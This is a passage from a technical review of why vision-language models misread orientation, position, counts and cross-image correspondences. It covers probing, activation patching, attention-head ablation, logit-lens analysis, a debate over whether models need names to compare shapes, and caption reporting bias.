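The researchers sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested newer encoders on 15 pairs of pictures for each kind. For each pair, an encoder had to match the two pictures with two descriptions. Random matching would succeed about 25% of the time. The table covers the kinds closest to geometry and structure, with colour for comparison. DFN is a later CLIP-type encoder, and all three encoders received images of 224 by 224 pixels.

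| Difference | Original CLIP | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Number | 20.0% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| Structure | 20.0% | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| Viewpoint | 13.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| All nine kinds | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

Later encoders roughly doubled the average score but stayed close to chance on orientation and position. Each pair counts for 6.7 points, so SigLIP's lead on orientation is two pairs. The comparison includes no encoders newer than 2023, so it doesn't cover SigLIP 2, which Qwen3-VL uses.

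The original CLIP was bound to do badly because the researchers chose pairs that it represents almost identically. Later encoders may have done better partly because they confuse different pairs. CLIP can also encode text incorrectly, as its trouble with word order shows, so it could fail to match "facing left" with the right picture even if the picture's vector contains the direction. The test also compares one overall vector per picture, while a VLM usually receives a vector for every patch.

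A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the encoder matters. Tong and colleagues gave LLaVA, an early open VLM, visual tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2, and its score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. Using larger images with CLIP alone raised the score only to 6.0%, although it gave the model more tokens than the two encoders together. So DINOv2 supplied information that CLIP had not supplied in usable form. Adding DINOv2 to the newer LLaVA-1.5 raised its score less, from 24.7% to 28.0%.

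A model's vectors can also contain visual details without separating them well. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper on Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models, looked for the vector direction corresponding to each visual concept. Adding such a direction to a model's vectors could make it call a red flower blue. The models made certain errors more often when the directions for two concepts overlapped more, although a trained probe could still tell those concepts apart.

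### From correlation to cause

Probes show what a model's vectors contain, but researchers need other methods, such as activation patching, to find out what affects the answer. Suppose a model correctly calls one banana blue and another yellow.

1. Run the model on the yellow banana and save its vectors at one layer.
2. Run it on the blue banana, but at that layer replace its vectors with the saved ones.
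3. Let the model finish, and see whether "blue" has become "yellow".

If the answer changes, the replaced vectors influence it. For partial effects, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, use the score

R = (Δpatched − Δtarget) / (Δsource − Δtarget)

Here Δ is the model's score for "yellow" minus its score for "blue", before it turns the scores into probabilities. The source run supplies the vectors, and the target run receives them. If Δ is 4 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 2 after patching, R is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. An R of 0 means the patch left Δ unchanged from the target run, and an R of 1 means Δ after patching equals its value in the source run.

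Patching tests whether a component can produce an effect. To test whether the model needs that component, researchers set its output to zero, which is called ablation.

Researchers can also change where the model attends without changing the vectors. *Gaze Heads* (2026) identified 100 heads that follow the part of an image being described. Forcing these heads to attend to another region made the model describe that region instead. Models whose encoders stayed frozen during training had no comparable set of heads. Liu and colleagues altered attention to find information that harms performance. In the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision, they blocked the text from attending to visual tokens whose keys hardly varied between images, and the score on the object-hallucination test POPE rose from 78.1 to 81.2.

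### Where sight and prior knowledge compete

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the final word-prediction step at each layer of ten models to see whether the word for an object's visible colour or its usual colour scored higher. The visible colour overtook the usual one between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

The colour was easy to decode long before that. Probes a tenth of the way through the model scored above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strength of the encoding, measured as the distance between the vectors for the altered and ordinary pictures, predicted individual outcomes barely better than chance, at 0.528 on the same scale. This is good evidence that weak encoding did not cause most of the colour errors.

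The same study's positive explanation has less support. The gap between the two words in the final layer predicted success, but the researchers counted an answer as correct when the visible colour scored higher in that layer, so the two measures are almost the same.

Their patching experiment is similarly limited and doesn't explain why a model would call a blue banana yellow. Replacing all the vectors at a layer chosen from this analysis with those from the ordinary picture changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%, so the models were still getting the colour from the visual tokens at that layer. But the inserted vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so after the patch the visual evidence itself indicated yellow.

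Lietzow and colleagues studied the reverse error, also reported in *Pixels Versus Priors*, in which a model shown a blue strawberry says that strawberries are usually blue. They tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. When asked for the usual colour of an object in an altered picture, the models gave it only 17.7–55.7% of the time. The researchers kept the picture the same and patched between a question about the colour in the picture and one about the usual colour.

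Only 2.5–4.8% of the heads had a strong effect, mostly in the second half of the network. When the researchers ablated the heads that helped carry the answer across, 68–96% of correct answers about the usual colour switched to the visible colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of answers about the visible colour changed. Some of these heads write the answer word directly, while most appear to control which information reaches it. The researchers conclude that these models follow the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

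The two runs differed only in the question, so the heads may partly respond to the word "usually" instead of balancing what the image shows against what the model learned in training. The researchers acknowledge this and repeated the analysis with a fixed question and different pictures. Ablating the heads found that way changed 1.8–40.6% of answers about the visible colour, so at least some models also have heads that are important for using what the image shows.

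Another test used a more varied set of odd pictures, including one of a cube-shaped watermelon. Ablation changed 38.1–59.3% of answers based on memory and 3.7–14.3% of answers based on the picture, though there were only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

These results seem to contradict the five-legged dog example, where the model answers from memory although the question is about the picture. But Lietzow and colleagues analysed only examples for which the model answered both questions correctly, which excludes cases of semantic anchoring. Ablating the same heads while a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog would be a direct test. If those heads cause the canonical answer, the bias rate should fall. Accuracy might rise much less, since models in VLMBias often gave another wrong number instead of the canonical one when the animal's identity was hidden.

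The clarity of the visual evidence probably matters as well. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) measured the relative influence of an image and a prior on the answers of three LLaVA-type models. It varied the evidence by blurring the images, adding noise or changing the object's size. It measured the prior as the model's preference between the two answers when given only text. The prior had a measurable effect in all but one version of the analysis. Such an influence changes few answers when the evidence is strong, as with an entirely blue strawberry, and many when it is weak, as with a thin extra leg.

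### Counting inside the model

Counting errors can arise even later, when the model turns a quantity into a word. Pang and colleagues found this in their small Go-board model. On boards with more than 49 stones, the most it had seen in training, its wrong answers clustered on 49 and on small numbers such as 5 and 6, and sometimes it gave no answer.

This weakens an argument from the studies of altered pictures, which held that a model that simply couldn't count would give many different wrong numbers. Go has no usual number of stones, yet the errors on a board with 75 stones still clustered on a few numbers. For altered animals, the argument has to rest on the wrong answers matching the animal's usual number of legs (four for a dog, eight for a spider), not just on their clustering.

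*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) uses three probes for counts from one to nine. One predicts the true count from a vector, a second predicts the model's own answer from the same vector, and a third predicts whether that answer is wrong. For a five-legged dog, the first might give five and the second four, which would show that both numbers can be read from the same vector. If both gave four, the correct count would probably have been lost earlier, or the first probe would have missed it.

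*Counting Circuits* (2026), by Liwei Che and colleagues, looked for a counting circuit, the set of components that together produce a count. Alzahrani and colleagues point out that it used ordinary images, in which prior knowledge doesn't conflict with the picture. It therefore can't show whether a familiar animal keeps the circuit from operating or overrides its result. The attention experiment in CounterCount did use conflicting pictures, but its small gain leaves most of the errors unexplained.

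### Attention and position

Two studies from 2025 examined why models misjudge where things are. Shiqi Chen and colleagues, in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, found that models were more often right about a spatial relation when their attention fell on the objects' locations. Sharpening the attention when a model was confident, and spreading it out when it wasn't, improved the answers. Jianing Qi and colleagues, in *Beyond Semantics*, argue that the vectors of visual tokens are so large that they obscure the signal marking each token's position. Shuffling the visual tokens had little effect on their models' scores. Scores would also change little if many of the questions didn't depend on position, so the result is most convincing for questions that require it.

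*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can attend to the relevant region of an image and still answer wrongly. Using masking to highlight those regions raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose a probe reads the number of legs from the direction w, and the next step of the model multiplies the vector h by a matrix M. If Mw = 0, then for any amount c

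M(h + cw) = Mh

The model's next step does not depend on the vector's component along w, so the model cannot use what the probe decodes from it, even if the probe is perfect. In real models, a direction rarely has no effect at all, but its effect can be very small.

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) had models match a marked shape in one image to one of four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, while a probe reading the model's internal vector at the position where it produces its answer reached 64%. Zhang then removed the part of the vector that the probe relied on, or made it two to four times as strong. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so it was apparently not using the signal the probe found.

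However, the edit changed only one layer, and other layers may have carried the same information. Even pushing the vector directly toward a different answer letter at that layer changed only 2.8–3.8% of answers on this task, so the method would have missed a modest influence.

A probe may also have help that the model lacks. When Zhang compared the vectors at the known locations of the shapes, the readout was right 100% of the time, 59 points above the model's own answers. However, the matching shapes were pixel-for-pixel copies, so the comparison succeeded almost perfectly on the encoder's output and mainly showed that the input was the same. When the probe was given only what the model uses to answer, the gap was 23 points. The same objection applies to the matching tasks of Fu and colleagues, and the BlindTest probes were trained on thousands of similar drawings.

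Part of the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's can come from the model's preference for certain answer letters. A model that favors "B" will do worse than its information allows, and researchers can correct for this by adjusting the letter scores using separate examples. In Zhang's task, the correction left a gap of 21.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. For the two-billion-parameter version, it removed the gap on familiar shapes, so the probe had found only information already in the model's own scores for those shapes.

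A more basic worry is that the probe may succeed without using the image. Zhang cites Liao and colleagues (2026), who show that probes can overstate how much a model relies on an image unless researchers also test with the image removed. The same applies to steering, in which researchers add a vector to push the model toward the right answer. If the probe or the steering still works on a plain grey picture, its success comes from something else, such as the wording of the question.

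When Zhang replaced both images with grey, the answer-position probe scored at most 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its earlier success depended on the pictures. But in a test of matching points between photographs, the readout from InternVL3.5-8B still scored 78.0% when Zhang greyed out everything except the drawn markers, compared with 80.4% on the full marked pictures. Most of that accuracy could have come from the markers alone, perhaps because matching points often lie in similar places.

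Even with grey pictures, a probe that separates five-legged dogs from ordinary ones might detect traces of the image generator's editing instead of the extra leg. Vo and colleagues' probe could be checked on four-legged dogs that the same generator had edited elsewhere in the picture, for instance by adding a second collar. If the probe classified these as five-legged, its score would not show that the encoder had detected the extra leg.

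## Whether models need a name for what they compare

Probes often recover information from a model's vectors that the model's answers don't reflect. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that this gap arises because VLMs match things across images by naming them. To find a star in a second picture, the model would identify the first shape as a star and then pick the option that is also a star. A scribble has no name, so the model would fall back on a rough description, which is often wrong. This could also explain why models did worse on unfamiliar scripts than on English letters when Qiu and colleagues changed the size of the characters.

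If the hypothesis is right, these models normally compare things by object identity, which also suggests wrong answers such as "four". But in November 2026, Zhang found nearly the same readout gap for shapes with and without names. Both papers tested only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and there appears to be no published test of the hypothesis on GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

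### Matching a point across two images

Each question from Shahgir and colleagues shows two images. The first has a point labelled REF, and the second has four points labelled A to D, one of which corresponds to REF. If REF is on the pedal of a bicycle, for example, the right answer is the point on the pedal of another bicycle. Guessing gives 25%. The researchers measured performance in three ways:

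- **Direct answer:** They began the model's reply with "The correct answer is (", so the model had to choose a letter immediately.
- **Written reasoning:** They asked the model to think step by step, and a separate language model extracted the letter from its reply.
- **Probe:** They took the visual tokens in a square of 30 by 30 pixels around each point and picked the option whose tokens were most similar to those of REF.

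The probe needs no training. A square can overlap several tokens, so the probe scores each option with

S(REF, option) = Σᵣ maxₒ sim(r, o)

where r runs over the tokens at REF and o over the tokens at the option. Each REF token contributes its similarity to the best-matching token at the option. The researchers repeated this at every layer of the language model and reported the best layer.

The researchers compared things with and without names in three kinds of picture. The first was photographs from SPair-71k, a dataset in which the same points are marked on every object of a kind. They sorted these keypoints by hand into named ones, such as a pedal, and unnamed ones, such as the place where a bicycle's handlebars meet the stem. The second was drawings of ten common shapes and of "squiggles", which are smooth curves through random points. The third was faces of celebrities the model could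 name and of people who don't exist. An image generator made four new pictures of each person, real or invented, so any flaws it introduced should affect both groups.

The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models in the study.

| | 2B, direct | 2B, reasoning | 2B, probe | 8B, direct | 8B, reasoning | 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named keypoints | 36.6% | 57.4% | 68.7% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
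| Unnamed keypoints | 32.4% | 42.2% | 60.2% | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Known shapes | 54.1% | 97.3% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 29.0% | 27.3% | 74.2% | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Known faces | 77.1% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 41.1% | 37.4% | 70.8% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

Both models were more accurate when the things they compared had names. This was clearest for squiggles, where Qwen3-VL-2B scored 29.0%, barely better than guessing, while the probe scored 74.2%.

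Written reasoning raised the 2B model's accuracy on known shapes by 43 points but lowered the 8B model's accuracy on squiggles by 19 points. The content of that reasoning may explain the difference. When comparing two aeroplanes, the 2B model described REF as the nose cone, found the option on the other plane's nose cone, and answered correctly. When comparing two cars, it placed REF at the top of the rear window, gave the same description to two of the options, and chose one that was actually at the bottom of the window. For a squiggle, it described a "roof-like" top and claimed that only one option had this feature.

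### Other differences between the named and the nameless

Keypoints provide weaker evidence than shapes because named and unnamed keypoints differ in more than their names. A pedal is a distinct object, while a joint between two tubes looks much like other joints. The 8B model's direct accuracy was 13.5 points lower on unnamed keypoints, but the probe's was also 7 points lower, so the unnamed points were probably harder to tell apart to begin with.

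Some of the unnamed keypoints may also be poorly defined. *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) criticises SPair-71k and similar collections for marking points by geometry, such as the midpoint of a television's edge, and for being inconsistent about, for example, what counts as the end of a train. Such points are likely to be in the unnamed group, and even a careful person could get them wrong.

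The results for faces don't clearly support the hypothesis. The 8B model's direct accuracy was 18.2 points lower for unknown faces than for known ones, and the probe's was 18.7 points lower. The gap between the probe and the model's better score was therefore almost the same for celebrities (7.6 points) as for invented people (8.4 points). Reasoning also made the 2B model worse at matching celebrities, although it should have been able to match them by name.

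InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B, from other model families, were also exceptions, with a larger gap for named keypoints than for unnamed ones. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to the models' weakness, since neither did much better than guessing when answering directly.

Dünkel and colleagues also tested the effect of words, using 2,000 questions about photographs of vehicles, furniture, animals and hand-held objects. They specified the part to find with a marked example in another photograph, with a written description such as "Center point of the front left wheel of a bus", or with both. A model got credit for a question only if it chose correctly in all four orderings of the options. A model that picked a point at random and kept to it in every ordering would get credit 25% of the time.

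All seven VLMs did better with the description than with the marked example. The best model scored 54.0% with the description and 34.2% with the example. This fits the hypothesis that models need words, but a description also removes the need to use a second image. With both the description and the example, all seven models did worse than with the description alone, and the best model fell to 30.8%. If the models had only lacked a name, adding the example should not have hurt, so handling two images must be a problem in itself.

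### Reading words from a star

If models match shapes by name, the names should appear somewhere inside them. Shahgir and colleagues looked for them with the logit lens, a method that converts a vector from the middle of a language model into words. Normally, only the vector from the last layer goes through this conversion. The logit lens applies it to the vector h at any layer ℓ:

p = softmax(W · norm(hℓ))

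Here norm rescales the vector, the matrix W gives each word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The studies of scene inference and of blue bananas described earlier used the same method.

The researchers applied it to one visual token from a drawing of a star in Gemma-3-12B. Up to about layer 30, the most probable words had nothing to do with the picture, such as "and" and "from". Over the next few layers they became "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed". At about layer 34 the top word was "star", and in the deepest layers it was "five". For a token from a photograph of the singer Jungkook, the top words changed from unrelated ones to his name and then to "BTS", his group. A token from a squiggle produced "legs".

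The star had five points, as stars usually do, so the word "five" may not come from counting. Repeating the test with a six-pointed star would show whether the model had registered the number of points or recalled it from the name.

To compare known and unknown shapes more generally, the researchers collected the top word for each of a shape's visual tokens and measured how much the sets for two shapes differ:

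Jaccard distance = 1 − (words in both sets) / (words in either set)

If a star gives {star, pointed, red} and a circle gives {circle, round, red}, the sets share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. If two squiggles give {legs, line, red} and {legs, line, curve}, the sets share two of four, so the distance is 0.5. The average distance was consistently higher for known shapes and faces than for unknown ones in the later layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

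So the models produce distinct words for things they recognise, but this doesn't establish that they use the words to answer. A stronger test would replace the star's vectors with a circle's at layer 34 and check whether the model then matches REF to a circle. The logit lens can also miss information in earlier layers, because W was trained only on the last layer's vectors.

### Teaching names

Shahgir and colleagues then gave the squiggles names, using three sets of ten: ordinary words such as "brick" and "anchor", human names such as "John", and random strings such as "0QK2Z2". They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B on questions such as "What is this shape called?" and "Is this a cup?" Each question used a single image with at most two shapes. They did not train the models to match shapes between images.

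| Direct accuracy on squiggles | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary words | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All three kinds of name helped both models. When Qwen3-VL-2B reasoned in writing after learning ordinary words, it stopped describing lines and identified REF and option D as stacks of bricks. Its Jaccard distances rose to about the level of known shapes, and the kinds of name that produced larger distances also produced higher accuracy. The kinds of name ranked differently in Gemma, where random strings worked best. The researchers suggest that name length may matter, since an ordinary word is one token and a random string is nearly five.

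However, the training must have done more than supply names. Before training, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 54.1% on common shapes, whose names it already knew. If the squiggles had lacked only names, the model should have scored about the same on them after training, but it scored 86.0%. The probe's accuracy on the squiggles also rose after training, so the model's vectors for the ten shapes had become easier to tell apart. Practice at distinguishing these shapes might have helped even if the model had learned no names.

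### Teaching comparison

In the second training experiment, the researchers trained the same two models on the matching task itself, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle images. They then tested the models on new squiggles and on mazes, whose straight walls and right angles make them look nothing like squiggles.

| New shapes | Qwen3-VL-2B, before | After | Gemma-3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
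| Squiggles as complex as in training | 28.8% | 98.7% | 31.9% | 98.7% |
| Much more complex squiggles | 28.7% | 61.4% | 27.0% | 63.2% |
| Mazes, grid size 5 | 28.6% | 90.5% | 31.9% | 99.3% |
| Mazes, grid size 10 | 24.0% | 62.8% | 28.0% | 81.1% |

Shahgir and colleagues call names sufficient but not necessary because of these results. In the first experiment, teaching the models names was enough to improve matching. In the second, the models matched mazes even though they had no names for them and had seen none during training, so they couldn't have relied on learned labels. Qwen3-VL-2B was more accurate after the second experiment's training than after learning ordinary words, but its Jaccard distance was lower. It was apparently using visual differences that the logit lens doesn't translate into distinct words.

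The evidence that names are not necessary for comparison is stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient. The maze results show directly that a model can compare things it has no name for. With names, Gemma reached only 41.0% to 65.1%, and for both models the effect of the names is hard to separate from the effect of practice with the shapes.

Training on squiggles also helped with photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 41.1% to 60.4% on unknown faces and from 36.6% to 52.3% on named keypoints, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% on unnamed keypoints. If the model had learned a general way to compare without names, accuracy on unnamed keypoints should have risen at least as much. Some of the improvement may come from learning how to do the task, such as how to find REF in the first image and the lettered options in the second.

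The benefit extended beyond multiple-choice questions. When the same model described the differences between two computer-generated scenes in its own words, an automatic judge gave high scores to 33.1% of its descriptions after training, up from 24.7% before.

### A gap with and without names

The probe that scored 74.2% on squiggles used the locations of REF and the options, which the researchers supplied to it but not to the model. Zhang therefore relied on the answer-position probe, which reads only the vector from which the model produces its answer.

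Zhang used squiggles and ten known outlines of the same size and line thickness. Both images contained the same four shapes in different places, so a model had to find the shape marked REF and match it, rather than look for the one shape that appeared twice.

With this probe, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was similar for squiggles and known shapes, differing by 1.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-2B. Names raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 41% on squiggles to 63% on known shapes, but they raised the probe's accuracy by nearly as much, so the model still failed to use about the same amount of information.

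The result is more certain for the larger model. With Zhang's correction for letter preferences, the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B was 21.3 points on squiggles and 19.0 on known shapes. For Qwen3-VL-2B, it was 6.0 points on squiggles and −0.2 on known shapes. This difference of about six points is near the most that chance would plausibly produce, so names may matter somewhat for the smaller model.

Zhang also tested the two steps that matching by name would require. Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the shape marked REF, and it could always give a shape's letter when told the shape's name. Multiplying the two success rates predicts that matching by name would get about 82% of the full questions right, but the model got only 63%. So when it answers without written reasoning, it doesn't reliably match by name even when it could.

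### Two points of failure

Zhang also used two tasks with photographs. One was to find the same physical point in two pictures of one scene. The other, which used SPair-71k, was to find the same part on two different objects. The information was lost at a different stage for copied shapes than for parts of different objects.

For copied shapes, the model compared the two images and the probe could read the result at the answer position, but the model did not use it. This happened in all three model families, with gaps of 15 to 25 points on squiggles in every model except Qwen3-VL-2B. Removing or amplifying the signal the probe read barely changed the answers.

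For parts of different objects, the result of the comparison mostly didn't reach the answer position. A probe there was no more accurate than the model itself (about 43–46% for Qwen3-VL-8B). The information was present earlier, in the visual tokens at the marked locations. A readout from those tokens was more accurate than the probe at the answer position by 16.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 25.9 for InternVL3.5-8B, and 14.3 for Gemma-3-12B.

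Qwen3-VL-8B did much better at matching the same point in two views of one scene, scoring 77.0%, only a few points below the probe.

Fixing the failure on copies requires changing how the model turns a finished comparison into a letter, while fixing the failure on object parts requires improving the comparison itself. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) also concludes, from two VLMs and three visual attributes, that the main bottleneck is using visual evidence rather than encoding it. Zhang's results show that using the evidence involves at least two separate steps, making the comparison and turning it into an answer.

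### The heads that compare images

The vision encoder processes each image separately, so any comparison has to happen in the language model. Since tokens can draw only on earlier ones, those from the second image must retrieve information from the first through attention. Zhang used this constraint to search for the attention heads responsible.

For each attention head, Zhang measured how strongly the tokens at each option attended to the matching shape in the first image. He then blocked the heads with the strongest attention, choosing a number that clearly affected accuracy (32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B).

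Blocking attention entirely can disrupt a model in other ways, so Zhang also kept the total attention to the first image constant and changed only where it went. Spreading it evenly or shuffling it lowered accuracy by 15 to 32 points on squiggles and on pairs of views of one scene. Doing the same to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. This is good evidence that the models use these heads for the comparison on those tasks. On object parts, the changes lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, so the untrained models barely used the heads there.

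The heads were also much less selective on object parts. For copied shapes in Qwen3-VL-8B, the correct option attended to REF about 10 times as strongly as the wrong options did. The ratio was 1.9 for two views of one scene and 1.3 for object parts.

One reason is that the wrong options also attended to REF, because it was the only marked point in the first image. When Zhang drew identical markers at the points corresponding to the wrong options, those options attended to their own points instead. In one example, this changed the model's answer to a wrong option. The heads therefore seem to respond first to what stands out and then to what matches. Zhang had expected each option to attend to its own counterpart without markers, and developed this explanation after the results showed that they didn't.

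Besides its key k and its value, each token has a query q, which the head compares with the keys of earlier tokens. The attention from token i to token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), apart from a fixed scaling factor. Zhang tried multiplying all the scores by 1.5 or 2, but it didn't help. This makes attention more concentrated but can't change which token has the highest score. Improving the comparison requires changing the queries or keys.

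### Training 0.02% of the parameters

Zhang next used 2,000 questions about object parts to train small additions to the query and key matrices of the comparison heads. This changed about 0.02% of each model's parameters. The table compares the results with those from other ways of training on the same questions.

| Part trained | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
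| Queries and keys of the comparison heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Queries and keys of random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| Queries and keys of heads with similar attention across images | 67.9% | 58.0% |
| All layers, with a similar number of parameters | 79.2% | 72.8% |

The gains of 28 and 25 points are large for such a small change, and they carried over to other tasks. With two views of one scene, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 78.2% to 93.4% and InternVL3.5-8B from 53.1% to 83.7%.

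But most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. Training random heads in the same layers worked almost as well, and training the comparison heads instead added only 3.6 and 2.1 points. Training a similar number of parameters spread over all layers worked better still. The experiment shows that a little training on matching fixes much of the problem, but it is only modest evidence for targeting these particular heads.

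The comparison heads had a larger role in another test. Zhang copied only their attention from the model trained in all layers into the untrained model. This recovered 35–51% of the improvement for Qwen3-VL-8B and 21–30% for InternVL3.5-8B, depending on the training run. Copying the attention of random heads recovered at most about 7%. Resetting the attention of the comparison heads in the trained model removed at most about 20% of the improvement, so the trained model had other ways to reach the answer.

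*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) finds that the heads that attend to the relevant image are not necessarily the ones that pass on its content, which is a reason for caution about choosing heads by attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang got a slightly better result (74.7%) by training the comparison heads' values, which determine the content the heads pass on, than by training their queries and keys.

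The training also made InternVL3.5-8B worse at matching copied shapes. Its score fell from 52.6% to 36.6% on squiggles and from 92.6% to 77.6% on known shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B improved on both.

### What would settle the disagreement

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that names raise accuracy, that models' vectors hold information the models don't use in their answers, and that training on matching helps even though it supplies no names. They disagree about whether the lack of a name explains why the models don't use that information.

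Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure the gap. Shahgir and colleagues subtract the better of the direct and reasoned scores from the probe's score. For Qwen3-VL-2B, this gives a gap of 2.7 points on known shapes and 45.2 on squiggles. But with direct answers alone, as in Zhang's study, their figures give gaps of 45.9 points on known shapes and 45.2 on squiggles. Names therefore narrowed this model's gap only when it could write them down. The larger Qwen models had much smaller gaps on known shapes even when answering directly, but they scored between 93.5% and 99.7% on those shapes, which left little room for a gap.

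The answer formats also differ. Shahgir and colleagues began the reply for the model and let it continue. Zhang compared the probabilities of the four letters, using a prompt chosen so that nearly all the probability went to them. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.7% on known shapes in the first study and 63% in the second. The drawings differed too, so the format may not be the only cause, but the 37-point gap is larger than most of the disputed effects.

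A decisive experiment would use the same drawings and both answer formats, with and without written reasoning. Researchers would teach a model names for half of a set of squiggles and give it equal practice with the other half, for example by asking about their colour or position. They would apply Zhang's probe at the answer position before and after training. If missing names cause the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, that gap should shrink only for the named half. If Zhang is right, the names should raise both accuracies and leave the gap about as large as before.

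It would also help to test the models on four different stars, only one of which matches REF. All four are called "star", so a model that matches by name would have to guess, while a model that compares shapes could find the right one.

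## Proposed causes and the training experiments that test them

If a model matches shapes by naming them, this may be partly because it learned from captions, which mostly name things. Researchers have also proposed that training pushes visual vectors too close to language, that models mix up the features of different objects, and that they can't carry out visual steps in sequence. Each proposal implies that a particular kind of training or input should help. The training experiments all used open models, and none of the studies below tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

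### Captions that leave geometry out

People who caption a photograph tend to mention only what they think a reader would want to know, a tendency called reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to say no more than the listener needs. For example, "a cat and a dog" is a more natural caption than "a cat left of a dog", which suggests that the position matters. If captions rarely state geometry, and training rewards a model only for visual information that helps with captions, the model should learn identity much better than geometry.

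Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of training text for phrases such as "right of" to find out how rarely captions state geometry. They then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way".

| Training text | States a spatial relation | States a count |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% |
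| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

A small example shows why contrastive training tolerates this. Take a batch of four images, showing a dog to the left of a ball, a cat, a bicycle and a cake. Suppose the encoder registers objects but not positions, and gives each image a similarity of 5 with the caption that names its objects and 0 with the others. The loss for the dog image is

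−log [ e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) ] ≈ 0.02

Learning positions could lower this loss by at most 0.02. Now replace the cake with a dog to the right of a ball, and let both dog captions state the side. The encoder gives both captions a similarity of 5, so the loss becomes

−log [ e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 2) ] ≈ 0.70

Learning positions would help a model a lot when a batch contains two captions that describe the same objects in opposite arrangements. Such a pair is unlikely, because at LAION's rate only about 33 captions in a batch of 32,768 state a spatial relation.

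In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism by training five small contrastive models on handwritten digits that varied in colour, thickness, size and other properties. Each model's captions always mentioned one chosen property and added one of the others at random. To measure what each model's vectors depended on, the researchers compared how similar the vectors were for images that shared a property and for images that didn't. Each model became biased toward the property that its captions always mentioned. So the loss doesn't inherently favour identity, and it can favour a geometric property such as thickness if the captions always mention it.

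The word counts in the table can be misleading. According to the same study, LAION's captions mention attributes more often than objects overall, yet models trained on them are biased toward objects. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention a given property of its image. The caption for a photograph of a dog will usually include "dog", but it may not mention the dog's colour, its size or where it is standing.

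A bias toward objects does not necessarily make a model worse at recognising attributes. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and attribute accuracy across 98 existing contrastive models. Models that were better at recognising objects tended to be better at attributes too.

### More captions and different captions

If reporting bias is the cause, training on more captions of the same kind should not help. Kamath and colleagues tested this on 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, using 412 photographs from What's Up, which tests four spatial relations. Models of five sizes scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and more computing power did not improve scores. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help either.

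VLMs fit this prediction less well. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6% with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion, though both were trained on the same data. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Molmo scored 75.5% and 87.6%, although spatial relations appear less often in Molmo's training text than in LLaVA's. Kamath and colleagues point out that Molmo's data also includes object coordinates, which a keyword search doesn't count. Models can therefore learn about position from sources other than descriptive captions.

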